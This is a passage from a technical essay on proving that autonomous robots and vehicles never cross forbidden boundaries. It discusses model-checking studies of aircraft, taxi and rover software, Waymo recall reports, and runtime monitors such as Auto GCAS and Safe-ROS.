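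One rule about positions requires that the leader never believe it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula is weaker. It requires only that if satellite 1 has the left position, it does not also have both the middle and right positions, so a leader that assigned the satellite to the left and middle would satisfy the formula.

### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

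Two studies of an unmanned aircraft set the precedent for Luckcuck's first recipe. Webster, Fisher and colleagues published the earlier one, *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in 2011. They chose three rules from the UK's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. Two are about turning right for oncoming aircraft and turning left near an aerodrome, and the third forbids taxiing without permission. They avoided rules about specific heights and distances because their model included neither.

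The pilot program had two versions. SPIN checked a simple one, written in SPIN's own language, within milliseconds. The other was written in Gwendolen and had 44 plans, and AJPF took minutes to hours to check a single rule against it. In both cases, the environment generated arbitrary alerts, such as "object approaching", without modelling any aircraft or airspace.

Webster and colleagues planted a typical programming error to test whether AJPF would detect it. They removed the priority that the program normally gives to collision avoidance over navigation. If both demands arose together near an aerodrome, the aircraft began to turn right and then turned left. AJPF detected the error when it checked the rule about head-on approaches.

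They then gave the program some of a good pilot's judgement. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and an unmanned aircraft that turned right would move into its path. The improved program turns left instead, which breaks the rule as they had first written it, so AJPF would have rejected the safer program under the original formula. They replaced that formula with three, covering the cases where the oncoming aircraft intends to turn right, intends to turn left, or has an unknown intention. The program satisfied all three.

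In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the earlier work with a new program that flies a simulated aircraft from its parking place to its destination. The program repeatedly polls seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the navigation system and a sensor that detects other aircraft. The researchers formulated 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does.

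One property required the program to delete every fuel reading eventually. AJPF found a violation after checking 28 states. The program failed to delete a reading it took before taxiing, so it could later hold two different readings and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. Simulator flights had not revealed this because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel. The programmers fixed the fault by adding one deletion to one plan. Checking the repaired program for the same property took almost two hours and covered 365 states.

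Some of the other properties are less demanding than the rules behind them. Three rules about avoiding collisions share one formula, which requires that whenever the program believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula contains no direction, distance or deadline, so a program that changed phase after the collision would satisfy it. Webster and colleagues argue that the formula is adequate because a separate planner then works out a route to the right, around the intruder. They assume that the planner and the flight controls do this correctly.

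### Keeping 500 feet apart

Another of the Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. Webster and colleagues first translated it in the same way, as a requirement that the program eventually take avoiding action after an alert from the sensor. To check the distance itself, they needed an environment model with positions, headings and speeds.

Their model contains one other aircraft, which flies straight at the unmanned one at the same altitude and never changes course. They also cut the pilot program down to the plans it needs for avoiding a collision. The program acquires the belief "separationUnsafe" only if the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and the property is

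□¬B separationUnsafe.

This formula refers to a belief, but the model supplies that belief based on the actual distance. The property therefore concerns both where the aircraft are and what the program chooses.

If the sensor has a fixed range, the model allows only one run. Webster and colleagues argue that checking this run with AJPF is still better than an ordinary test, because AJPF checks every step against an exact property and returns the steps that led to any violation. This advantage is modest, and the verification was more useful when they let the range vary from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, which makes about a thousand runs. The aircraft stayed at least 500 feet apart in all of them.

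Such a model can be inaccurate. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in a detailed flight simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed its heading instantly. When Webster and colleagues gave it the simulator's turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the distance in the model fell to 929 feet, and AJPF again found no violation at any range. The remaining error of 109 feet doesn't affect the result at this range if the limit is 500 feet. If the limit were 850 feet, the aircraft would comply in the model but break the rule in the simulator.

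Adding detail to the model also meant that AJPF checked fewer situations. When alerts are arbitrary, AJPF can check the program both with and without an intruder at every step. In the detailed model, an alert arises only when the simulated aircraft come close enough. Webster and colleagues point out that if no aircraft in such a model ever approached head-on, AJPF would never examine the plans for that situation. They recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

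### Handing over control

*Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a Gwendolen program for a driverless taxi that moves over a small grid. If the taxi can steer around an obstacle, the program stays in control. If the road is dangerous, for example because of ice, or the taxi can't avoid an obstacle, the program hands control to the human driver, provided it believes the driver is ready. If it doesn't believe this, it sounds an alarm and either slows down for ice or brakes for the obstacle.

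Alves and colleagues did not want the program to choose between several harmful options. People disagree about the right choice, and in some countries it may be illegal to settle it in advance with an algorithm.

AJPF was used to check four properties. One requires the taxi to brake if it believes that it can't avoid an obstacle and does not believe that the driver is ready. In that situation, a missing report about the driver makes the taxi brake, which is the safer outcome, whereas a rover that receives no report from its obstacle sensor may drive on.

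In the published text, the plans test for a belief called "unavoidable_obstacles", but the formula refers to "unavoidable_obstacle". This is probably a misprint, but if the actual program and formula differed in this way, the result would be vacuous.

Alves and colleagues suggest a possible extension in which a car drives itself only on motorways and needs a human driver everywhere else. That would be a spatial barrier for the program, though the car could still leave the motorway with a human driving.

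*Verifiably Safe Decision-Making for Autonomous Systems* (Yang, 2023) describes a logistics system with three mobile robots, in which the final decision depends on a second check. The robots' decision rules are written in vGOAL, and Yang's translator turns them into a model for the model checker PRISM or Storm. Yang calls a set of rules sound if at least one feasible and safe plan achieves all the goals. Soundness doesn't prove that the robots will never choose to cross a barrier, because robots that have a safe plan may also have an unsafe one.

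The software therefore also checks each decision while the robots are working. About every tenth of a second, it receives sensor data, derives a decision and passes it on only if it meets the safety requirements. Yang and Holvoet had proposed this addition because a check in advance can't use live sensor data and may have too many states to search. The running system has to examine only its current state at each step.

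Yang demonstrated the system in an error-free run, a run with a minor error and a run with a fatal error. Yang had not yet proved that the program deriving the decisions works correctly, and left that proof for future work.

### How close these results come to a barrier

None of these studies proves that a vehicle never chooses to enter a forbidden area, whatever reports it receives. The 500-foot check comes closest because it concerns a real distance, but it covers only one type of encounter.

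The taxiing rule is the closest in form to a barrier, since it forbids an aircraft to taxi in certain areas of an aerodrome without permission, much as a barrier forbids a rover to enter a strip of floor. The formula, however, requires only that whenever the program believes the aircraft is taxiing, it also believes that it has clearance. It does not include the areas themselves. Webster and colleagues assume that the planner produces only routes that the clearance covers, so whether the aircraft stays out of the forbidden areas depends on software that they did not verify.

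The evidence is better for barriers in Luckcuck's broad sense, which restrict decisions of any kind. The aircraft program never orders a taxi route unless it has a belief about its fuel level. A satellite never reports being in position unless it believes it is. Replacing the fuel condition with "the next square is permitted" would give a rule for the corridor rover, and AJPF could check that rule in the same way. So a spatial barrier seems provable in principle, at least for a simple map.

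A large map could be a practical obstacle. In the journal version of their study, Dennis and colleagues timed a check of a search robot on grids of different sizes:

| Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 52 | 31 s |
| 4 × 4 | 87 | 1 min 38 s |
| 5 × 5 | 132 | 4 min 48 s |
| 6 × 6 | 187 | 14 min 6 s |

The number of states grows roughly in line with the number of squares, but the time triples with each extra row and column. At that rate, a 10 × 10 grid would take about 19 hours. Dennis and colleagues blame how slowly Gwendolen works through its reasoning rules, not AJPF itself. A faster interpreter might therefore help, and so might merging squares, as in the corridor.

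The number of states is a poor guide to how much effort a check takes. The satellite check with three unreliable thrusters processed about 3.5 states per second, while the repaired aircraft program needed almost 20 seconds per state. Different computers can hardly explain a gap that large. Part of the reason is probably that a single state may involve far more reasoning in one program than in another.

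All these programs are small by the standards of commercial software. Their size may be less of a weakness than it seems, because a decision component can leave most of the work to other software. Webster and colleagues expected in 2011 that most parts of an aircraft's decision-making would be about as simple as those they had checked, and that many of the Rules of the Air would be similarly simple. Later programs are not necessarily larger. The component that Benjumea and colleagues added to their robot in 2025 only decides when to stop the robot.

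### From demonstrations to service

Remote Agent is the only one of these systems that controlled an operational craft. The check before its flight covered a handmade model of part of an early version of the system. The satellite program ran on hardware in a test facility, and the aircraft and the taxi existed only in simulation. Yang's robots were real, but the evidence about them comes from demonstrations. None of the studies reports that a verified decision component went into routine service.

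Webster and colleagues intended their results as evidence for aviation authorities, but warned in 2011 that obeying the Rules of the Air is not enough for certification. Certification also requires evidence about the sensors, motors and flight controls, separately and together. If a manufacturer already has piloting software in another language, someone must also show that the model matches that software.

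*Symbolic AI*, one argument in an online template for a safety case, suggests what else a regulator might want. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This argument covers a Gwendolen program that makes decisions about avoiding collisions. Developers would restrict themselves to a safe subset of the language, run PathFinder on the robot's own processor, and then test the program on the robot. They would also need a Java virtual machine qualified to a recognised safety level. The template has a placeholder for the hardware's name and a remark in brackets that researchers at York "have done some work" on such a virtual machine.

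The developers would translate the requirements by hand from structured English, once into Gwendolen and once into a form that AJPF can check. If they misread a requirement in the same way both times, AJPF would find no error. The template's description of the result as a "formal mathematical proof end-to-end", from the requirements to the code on the robot, is therefore too strong.

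## When never choosing to cross means never crossing

Even if a robot's program never chooses to move past a barrier, Luckcuck concedes, the robot "could conceivably do so by accident". Several different failures could cause such an accident, and each has to be ruled out by a further premise. A model checker can prove that the repaired corridor program never issues move_to(3). To conclude that the rover never enters square 3, an inspector must also accept that:

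- the reports that the barrier rule depends on are true;
- the rover starts in the square where the program believes it is;
- the motors do what the program asks, so each command moves the rover exactly one square in the right direction;
- the rover can stop before it leaves its destination square;
- nothing else moves the rover.

Given these premises, the rover's real position and the program's belief about it start out the same and change together. The believed position is never square 3, so the rover never reaches square 3.

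The corridor proof doesn't need the first premise. The model checker tried every combination of the two obstacle reports, true or false, and the repaired program never issued move_to(3). A false report could make the rover hit a vehicle, but it couldn't make the program choose to cross. The premise would matter if the developers defined the barrier by the measured distance to a drum, because a scanner that missed the drum could then make a forbidden move look permitted.

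If any of the other four premises fails, the rover can end up in front of the drums. Even a failed move away from the barrier can lead to a crossing. Suppose the rover is in square 2 of an empty corridor and the program commands it to move back to square 1, but the wheels spin on a wet floor and the rover stays where it is. The program now records the rover as being in square 1, so it issues move_to(2). This time the wheels grip, and the rover drives into square 3, crossing the barrier.

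For this barrier, position errors matter only if the rover is further forward than the program's estimate, and engineers can make that less likely by biasing the estimate towards the drums. If the rover is one square further back than estimated, it just turns around one square early.

### The search-and-rescue deduction

Dennis and colleagues work through a deduction of this kind for a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person trapped in rubble. They first used AJPF to verify a property that concerns only the robot's beliefs:

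□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes, for each of the nine squares, that it is in that square. They then add three premises about the world. In slightly simplified notation, with "together" meaning that the robot and the person are in the same square, these are:

- Correct sensors: □(B human ↔ together). The robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square.
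- Correct movement: □(B at(x,y) ↔ robot_at(x,y)), for every square. The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- Stationary person: □person_at(x,y), for some square. The person stays in one square throughout.

The conclusion is ◇(B human ∧ together), which means that the robot eventually finds the person and believes it has done so. The argument has two cases:

1. Suppose the robot believes at some moment that it sees a person. Its sensors are correct, so the two are in the same square, and the robot has found the person.
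2. Suppose it never believes this. By the verified property, it eventually believes it is in the person's square. Its movement is correct, so it really is there, and the person hasn't moved. Since the sensors are correct, the robot must then believe it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. This case is therefore impossible.

An automatic prover, the Logics Workbench, confirmed the deduction for the nine squares. Without all three premises, only a weaker conclusion follows:

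| Premise dropped | What can go wrong | What still follows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sensors | The robot drives through the person's square without detecting anyone, or mistakes something else for a person. | At some point the robot either believes it sees a person or is in the person's square. |
| Correct movement | The wheels slip, and the robot believes it has searched a square it never reached. | If the robot ever believes it sees a person, it has found one. |
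| Stationary person | The person crawls from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched. | The robot either finds the person or visits every square. |

The movement premise is stricter than the deduction requires and too strict for a real robot to satisfy. In the program Dennis and colleagues print, the robot adds the belief at(x,y) just before it issues the command to drive there, so the belief is false until the robot arrives. The deduction still works if the premise requires only that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it is there then or gets there later. A barrier needs a premise without that leeway, because a rover that is on the wrong side for only a moment has still crossed.

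All three premises contain the word "always", which is hard to guarantee for hardware. Suppose each of the rover's moves goes as commanded with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The probability that 1,000 moves all go as commanded is then 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Not every failed move leads to a crossing, but the deduction no longer rules one out. Dennis and colleagues would therefore like to prove theorems that include probabilities. In their example, the sensors and the actions are each 98% reliable, and it follows that the agent avoids believing it has reached a bad state 97% of the time. These figures only illustrate the form of such a theorem.

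### Joining the proof to one about motion

The premises about motors and stopping concern continuous motion, so they need a different kind of proof. Dennis and colleagues show how to combine the two kinds of proof in a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. They build on work by Loos and colleagues, who used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion.

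Loos and colleagues started with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars and lanes. In the two-car model, the leader may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes allow. The follower has three options:

- It may always brake at a rate of b or more.
- It may choose any acceleration if it is a safe distance behind the leader.
- It may remain at a standstill if it has already stopped.

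"Safe" has to allow for the worst case. The follower may accelerate at its maximum rate, A, for the whole reaction time, ε, and then brake only at rate b, while the leader brakes at the maximum rate, B. The calculation extends the stopping-distance formula for the rover to two moving vehicles. If the follower is at position x<sub>f</sub> with speed v<sub>f</sub>, and the leader is at x<sub>l</sub> with speed v<sub>l</sub>, it gives

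x<sub>f</sub> + v<sub>f</sub>²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv<sub>f</sub>) < x<sub>l</sub> + v<sub>l</sub>²/(2B).

The left side is where the follower would stop, and the right side is where the leader would stop. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with A = 2 and b = B = 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second. The follower would need 111.35 metres to stop and the leader would need 90, so the gap must be more than 21.35 metres.

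Dennis and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen program that follows these safety rules but also has goals of its own, such as driving at the speed limit. AJPF proved that it accelerates only if it believes "safe". The two proofs therefore establish different things:

| Proof | What it establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera | A follower that keeps to the three options never hits the leader. | The cars move as the equations describe, the limits A, b and B are right, and the follower reacts within ε. |
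| AJPF | This program never accelerates unless it believes "safe". | Nothing about whether the belief is true. |

Joining them requires the premise that the program believes "safe" only when the inequality holds. Dennis and colleagues state that they assume the calculation is correct. If a programmer forgot the term εv<sub>f</sub>, the required gap in the example would shrink from 21.35 metres to 0.35 metres. AJPF would return the same result, because it does not check how other software decides what is safe.

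Even with that premise, the published AJPF property requires less than the KeYmaera model does. When the distance isn't safe, a moving follower in the KeYmaera model has to brake, while the AJPF property only forbids it to accelerate. A car that kept a constant speed as it closed in on the leader would satisfy the AJPF property and crash. The Gwendolen program has a plan for braking when "safe" disappears, but this property doesn't test it. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a further check, which found that once the car has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. This is closer to the KeYmaera requirement but sets no deadline, and the KeYmaera proof needs the car to react within ε.

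In a study of vehicle platoons, in which each car automatically follows the one in front, researchers used a model checker called UppAal for properties with deadlines, which AJPF's language can't express. They used AJPF to prove that a car never starts to join a platoon unless it believes it has received the leader's agreement. They then used UppAal to prove that if a car receives an agreement, the car behind the gap has already made room. From these results, they concluded that no car starts to join until there is room. Here too, the conclusion depends on a premise connecting belief to fact: a car must not believe it has received an agreement when it hasn't.

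For the corridor rover, the second proof would have to show that each command, given at the centre of one square, brings the rover to rest in the intended square, and that the rover stays within those two squares on the way. KeYmaera could prove this for a model of the rover, but someone would still have to measure the floor's grip.

### Watching the assumptions

Developers can also check some premises while the robot runs. The cruise control researchers did this for their assumptions about the driver, which they had added to reduce the number of states from 4,906 to 1,677. They wrote the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. One tool turned the expression into the environment model for AJPF, and another turned it into a monitor for the running car. After each permitted event, the monitor works out which events may come next and reports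 a violation if a different one arrives. Since the proof and the monitor use the same expression, they can't rest on different versions of the assumptions.

The researchers tested the monitor on the modified program that was correct only if the driver never accelerated unsafely. When they ran the program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor raised a warning. The warning means that the proof no longer covers what the car may do, not that the car has done anything dangerous. The software could then record the event, hand control to a person or switch to a fail-safe mode. Luckcuck cites a vehicle that stops safely when its surroundings no longer match the model used in its proof, for example because another vehicle is too close.

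A warning can come too late. The original, faulty corridor program is safe as long as nothing comes up behind the rover, so developers might lock the entrance and monitor whether that assumption holds. If a vehicle first appears when the rover is in square 0 or 1, there is still time to react. If the rover is already in square 2, the report that triggers the warning also makes Plan 1 issue move_to(3), so the warning helps only if something can hold back the command.

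A monitor also can't detect a false belief if all the reports look normal. If a technician puts the rover down in square 1 instead of square 0, no obstacle report will reveal the mistake. Developers need a separate measurement, such as a painted stripe between squares 1 and 2 and a sensor under the rover to detect it. The rover should cross the stripe only when it carries out move_to(2) and when it returns to square 1. The misplaced rover would cross it during move_to(1), one move before reaching the drums. The stripe would also help catch the rover whose wheels spin in square 2, because the sensor wouldn't detect the expected crossing on the way back. The stripe would give no warning of a slide from square 2 into square 3.

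### Driverless taxis and closed roads

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven into or past barriers. Waymo did not verify the taxis' planners in the way described above, so these incidents are not failures of such a proof, but they do show how hard it can be to tell a false belief from a bad choice.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more. Nobody was injured. The recall applied to the software in 1,212 vehicles, all of which had received an update by the end of December 2024. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded, and the field for the cause is marked "not reported". A proof that a car never chooses to drive into a detected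 chain might have exposed the fault beforehand if the car detected the chain and drove on, but it would not have helped if the car didn't detect the chain.

The cause is clearer in some incidents in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On six occasions in April 2026, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. A program with a verified rule against entering a closed ramp could have done the same, because it would not have detected that the ramp was closed. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes these incidents to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

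Waymo updated the software in June, but its cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company has since recalled all 4,488 cars and, for now, stopped them from using freeways. Waymo therefore no longer has to assume that the cars can recognise a closed freeway lane, but the taxis are less useful.

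### The objection that this is the easy part

A sceptic could reply that the proof covers the easy part of the problem. In the cruise control program, a short rule permits acceleration only if the car believes "safe", and a careful reader can see this without a model checker. The hard part was deriving the safe distance, and on a real road it would be measuring the positions and speeds. In the corridor, too, checking twelve belief states takes much less effort than establishing that a rover won't slip.

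This is a fair objection to presenting the proof as evidence that a robot is safe. But decisions that look easy can still go wrong when several rules interact. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an example involving school buses. Waymo's software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. There were no collisions, but police issued 12 citations.

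This closely resembles the fault in Plan 1 of the corridor program, which makes room for a vehicle behind the rover without checking the barrier. The feature existed before the update, but the software had not previously made this misjudgement in these encounters. A model checker that supplies reports at random can produce an unlucky combination without an update. If a symbolic component had made this decision, the model checker would have tried "stop arm out" together with "blocking a bus" and returned the run in which the car drives on. The proof would have protected against a false belief about blocking the bus, but not against a failure to see the stop arm.

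Waymo's fix was to stop the software from prioritizing the first concern over the second, but this may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases.

Defenders of the method can also point out that the deduction gives the inspector a list of what still needs checking. Brake tests can support the premise about stopping, and a survey of the floor can support the one about grip. However, the list contains only assumptions that someone has written down. For instance, Dennis and colleagues' environment model assumes that reasoning takes no time, but this assumption doesn't appear in any of their formulas.

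The proof's practical value depends on how often robots cross barriers by choice rather than for other reasons. Waymo's reports aren't enough to determine this for its taxis, because they often don't specify whether perception or the response to it was at fault. A proof about the decision component would make such cases easier to investigate. If a taxi with a verified rule against driving into detected gates hit one anyway, investigators could focus on the detection, the brakes and the assumptions behind the proof.

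## Enforcing the barrier while the system runs

If an unlucky report arrives just as the rover reaches square 2, a warning alone comes too late. Runtime enforcement adds a monitor that receives each command before the motors do and blocks or replaces any that would take the rover across the barrier.

For the original corridor program, with its faulty Plan 1, a simple monitor would discard move_to(3) and pass on every other command. This would prevent the crossing that the model checker found, and the monitor's builders wouldn't need to know the program's plans. Enforcement therefore works with any decision component, whether it is a BDI agent, a neural network or a person.

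In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce run time assurance, the engineering term for systems that change a controller's commands when safety requires it. They point out that developers can alter the main controller without repeating the safety verification. By contrast, changing one plan in the corridor program meant checking all 12 states again.

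### What the monitor measures and where it sits

The simple corridor monitor has no information about the rover's actual position. If a technician puts the rover down one square too far forward, the monitor will allow move_to(2), which takes the rover into square 3. A better monitor would take its own measurement, for example by using a laser to find the distance to the drums and subtracting the width of the empty strip in front of them.

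A monitor that checks only destinations will miss a route that crosses the barrier between two permitted waypoints, but one that checks the velocity commands for the motors can stop the rover on any route. A monitor of this second kind is available for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for connecting the programs that run a robot. ROS's *nav2 collision monitor* describes it as an independent program that runs below the navigation software and filters the velocity commands, slowing or stopping the robot when necessary. ROS Index's *Nav2 Collision Monitor* adds that it uses sensor data directly and bypasses the route planners, so a planner's mistake can't affect its checks.

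A rover's velocity commands show little about why it is moving. If a barrier forbids entering an area without permission, the monitor also needs data on whether the rover has permission. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for unmanned aircraft with a separate monitor at each level, from the assignment of tasks down to the control loop that keeps the aircraft stable. At any level, all commands have to go through the monitor, because it can't block commands that a remote control, for example, sends straight to the motors.

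### How early it has to act

A rover one centimetre short of the barrier hasn't broken any rule, but at 0.5 metres per second it can no longer avoid doing so. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish between states that satisfy the rule now and "safe" states, from which the system can go on satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the first group but not the second. The monitor has to keep the system within the second group, and it can do so by repeating three steps:

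1. Predict where the rover will be if it follows the command until the next check.
2. Work out whether it could still stop before the barrier from there.
3. If so, pass on the command. If not, brake now.

Suppose the rover has the same brakes and reaction time as before, so it needs 0.225 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the rover covers 0.05 metres between checks.

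| Distance to barrier now | Distance at next check | At least 0.225 m? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m | 0.30 m | yes | pass on the command |
| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | yes | pass on the command |
| 0.25 m | 0.20 m | no | brake |

The rover stops 0.025 metres before the barrier. If the monitor took an extra 0.1 seconds to process its readings, the rover would travel another 0.05 metres and cross it.

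Developers can calculate a rover's stopping distance in advance. For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can simulate the emergency manoeuvre at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but that the prediction may become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

Acting too early is also a problem. Auto GCAS had to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers counted an intervention as a nuisance if at least 1.5 seconds remained in which to act. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off. An unnecessary stop is much less of a problem for a rover, so its developers can allow a larger margin, but they also have to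 consider whether operators will tolerate the extra stops.

### Stopping and starting again

When the monitor intervenes, it needs a safe action to fall back on. For most ground robots, this is some form of stop. Bednarczyk and Doisy (2026), in a talk at a French ROS conference, recommended cutting the motors' torque at once if a robot has entered a forbidden zone, but slowing it under control first if it is only approaching one. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to keep flying in a safe circle.

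Developers also have to decide when the monitor returns control. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor "unlatched" if it does so as soon as the danger is over. Such a monitor may switch back and forth rapidly, which can wear out the motors. A "latched" monitor waits for a further condition, such as a manual reset.

The monitor also has to tell the decision component when it blocks a command. If the monitor silently discards move_to(3), the rover stays in square 2, but the corridor program still updates its position belief to square 3. Once the obstacle behind has gone, Plan 4 moves the rover back to square 1, and the program updates its position belief to square 2. If this happens again, the position belief will be two squares too far forward, and the next two moves back will take the rover out of the other end of the corridor. To prevent this, the program needs a plan for responding to each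 report of a blocked command, and developers have to include those reports in the environment model when they check the program.

The system enforcing the barrier needs a rule for faulty sensors. Auto GCAS must not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. For a rover that can safely stand still, it usually makes more sense to intervene and stop the rover when sensor readings no longer arrive.

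### Shields and backup controllers

A shield is a monitor that a tool generates from a safety property. The tool works as in synthesis, but stops once it has ruled out the forbidden moves. In the corridor, the shield would replace "forward" in square 2 with, say, "wait" and pass on every other move. Developers don't have to specify everything the rover should do, because the decision component still chooses how to carry out the rover's task. But the tool also relies on a model of the corridor, and if that model is wrong, the shield may let the rover cross the barrier.

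The Simplex architecture has four parts: a main controller, a simpler backup controller, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers. Developers often verify everything except the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues explain that they can leave even the backup controller unverified if the monitor checks its proposals:

1. Before passing on a command, the monitor obtains from the backup controller a manoeuvre that could follow it.
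2. The monitor simulates this manoeuvre. It checks that the vehicle stays out of the forbidden area and ends in a state where it can safely remain.
3. If the manoeuvre passes, the monitor stores it and passes on the command.
4. If not, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre that the monitor stored last.

If the vehicle starts with a safe manoeuvre and the simulation is accurate, the vehicle will always have one. The argument is by induction, like the argument that the rover never leaves the permitted squares.

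In all these designs, the monitor is itself a small decision component, since it decides whether to intervene. Luckcuck warns that a monitor written as ordinary software only shifts the burden of verification to the monitor, although the monitor is likely to be simpler than the system it watches. A second monitor that checked the first would also need to be verified. Static verification of the monitor avoids this regress, and a monitor is often small enough for it.

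### Safe-ROS

Benjumea and colleagues applied static verification to a monitor in Safe-ROS, their architecture for robots in safety-critical places. Their robot is a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, and ordinary ROS navigation software drives it between inspection points. Three more programs make up the safety system:

- A Java program turns the laser scanner's distances into the report "too close".
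- A Gwendolen agent responds to this report by ordering a stop.
- An interceptor, written in Python, receives the navigation software's velocity commands. It normally passes them on unchanged, but after a stop order it replaces them with zero velocity.

The agent has a single plan:

+too_close : {True} ← stop_moving, +stopped

The guard "True" always holds, so the agent uses the plan whenever it acquires the belief "too_close". It orders the robot to stop, then adds the belief that the robot has stopped.

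The requirement in English is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues translated it into logic with a requirements tool called FRET, and AJPF verified this property:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

To check the interceptor, they wrote a model of it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny automatically proved three obligations:

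1. When the interceptor starts, there is no stop request.
2. When a message arrives, the interceptor sets the stop request to the message's value, true or false.
3. If there is a stop request, the output is zero velocity. Otherwise, it is the incoming command.

They then tested the complete system on a tour of three inspection points and back, both in simulation and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. The agent had to stop the robot several times in simulation. In the laboratory, the robot also stopped for obstacles that they moved while it was driving. They don't report the robot's speed, its stopping distances or the number of trials.

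### What the Safe-ROS proofs cover

The property that AJPF checked is much weaker than the requirement. "Immediately" became "eventually", because AJPF can't check deadlines, so an agent that waited an hour before ordering the stop would pass. The property also concerns a belief that the agent adds itself. Suppose a programmer deleted the stop order and left only this:

+too_close : {True} ← +stopped

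The agent would satisfy the property even while the robot drove into the obstacle. A better property would be □(B too_close → ◇A stop_moving), which requires the agent to order the robot to stop.

The result may also be vacuous. The part of the environment model that Benjumea and colleagues print supplies the report "stopped" at random but never "too_close". If the full model doesn't supply "too_close" either, the property holds whatever the plan is. Developers could find out by checking □¬B too_close. The agent itself is probably correct, because its one plan plainly orders a stop.

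The Dafny proof covers a model of the interceptor, not the Python program that runs on the robot. The model also differs from the written description, in which driving resumes when stop orders cease. In the model, a stop request lasts until a "false" message cancels it, but the printed code for the agent's environment sends only "true", so a robot that behaved this way would never move again after its first stop. The real interceptor presumably has some rule for resuming, but the proof doesn't cover it.

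Neither proof shows that 5 centimetres is enough. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the rover, it is enough only at speeds below about 0.17 metres per second. The printed code also compares this limit with the obstacle's distance from the scanner. If the scanner sat 20 centimetres behind the front bumper and no other code corrected for this, an obstacle straight ahead would touch the bumper well before the agent received a report. Watanabe's *safety_limiter* describes a different approach for ROS robots, in which a program predicts the robot's motion and limits its speed to avoid collisions.

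Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't account for perception errors, late messages or faulty motors. They say the safety system should be independent of the navigation software, ideally with its own processor and sensors, but in the prototype the two share a computer and a laser scanner. If the scanner misses an obstacle, the navigation software may steer into it and the agent won't order a stop. Bednarczyk and Doisy hold that ROS 2, the successor to the version Benjumea and colleagues used, should never carry out a safety function itself. They would let it request a stop, but require a certified channel with documented failure rates to perform it.

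Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. They want later versions to do things a cut-off can't, such as driving the robot back to a door, which would help when the robot isn't safe where it has stopped.

### Combining proof, monitor and physical barrier

A monitor with its own measurement can support the stronger statement that the rover never crosses the barrier, whatever the decision component estimates or commands. The statement still holds only if the measurements are accurate, the monitor reacts fast enough, the brakes are good, and nothing else moves the rover.

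Suppose the corridor has all three safeguards: a proof that the program never issues move_to(3), a monitor that measures the distance to the drums, and a rail between the logical barrier and the drums.

| What goes wrong | Proof | Monitor | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer writes a plan that crosses the barrier | reveals the fault before use | stops the rover in time | protects the drums |
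| A technician puts the rover in the wrong square | no help | stops the rover in time | protects the drums |
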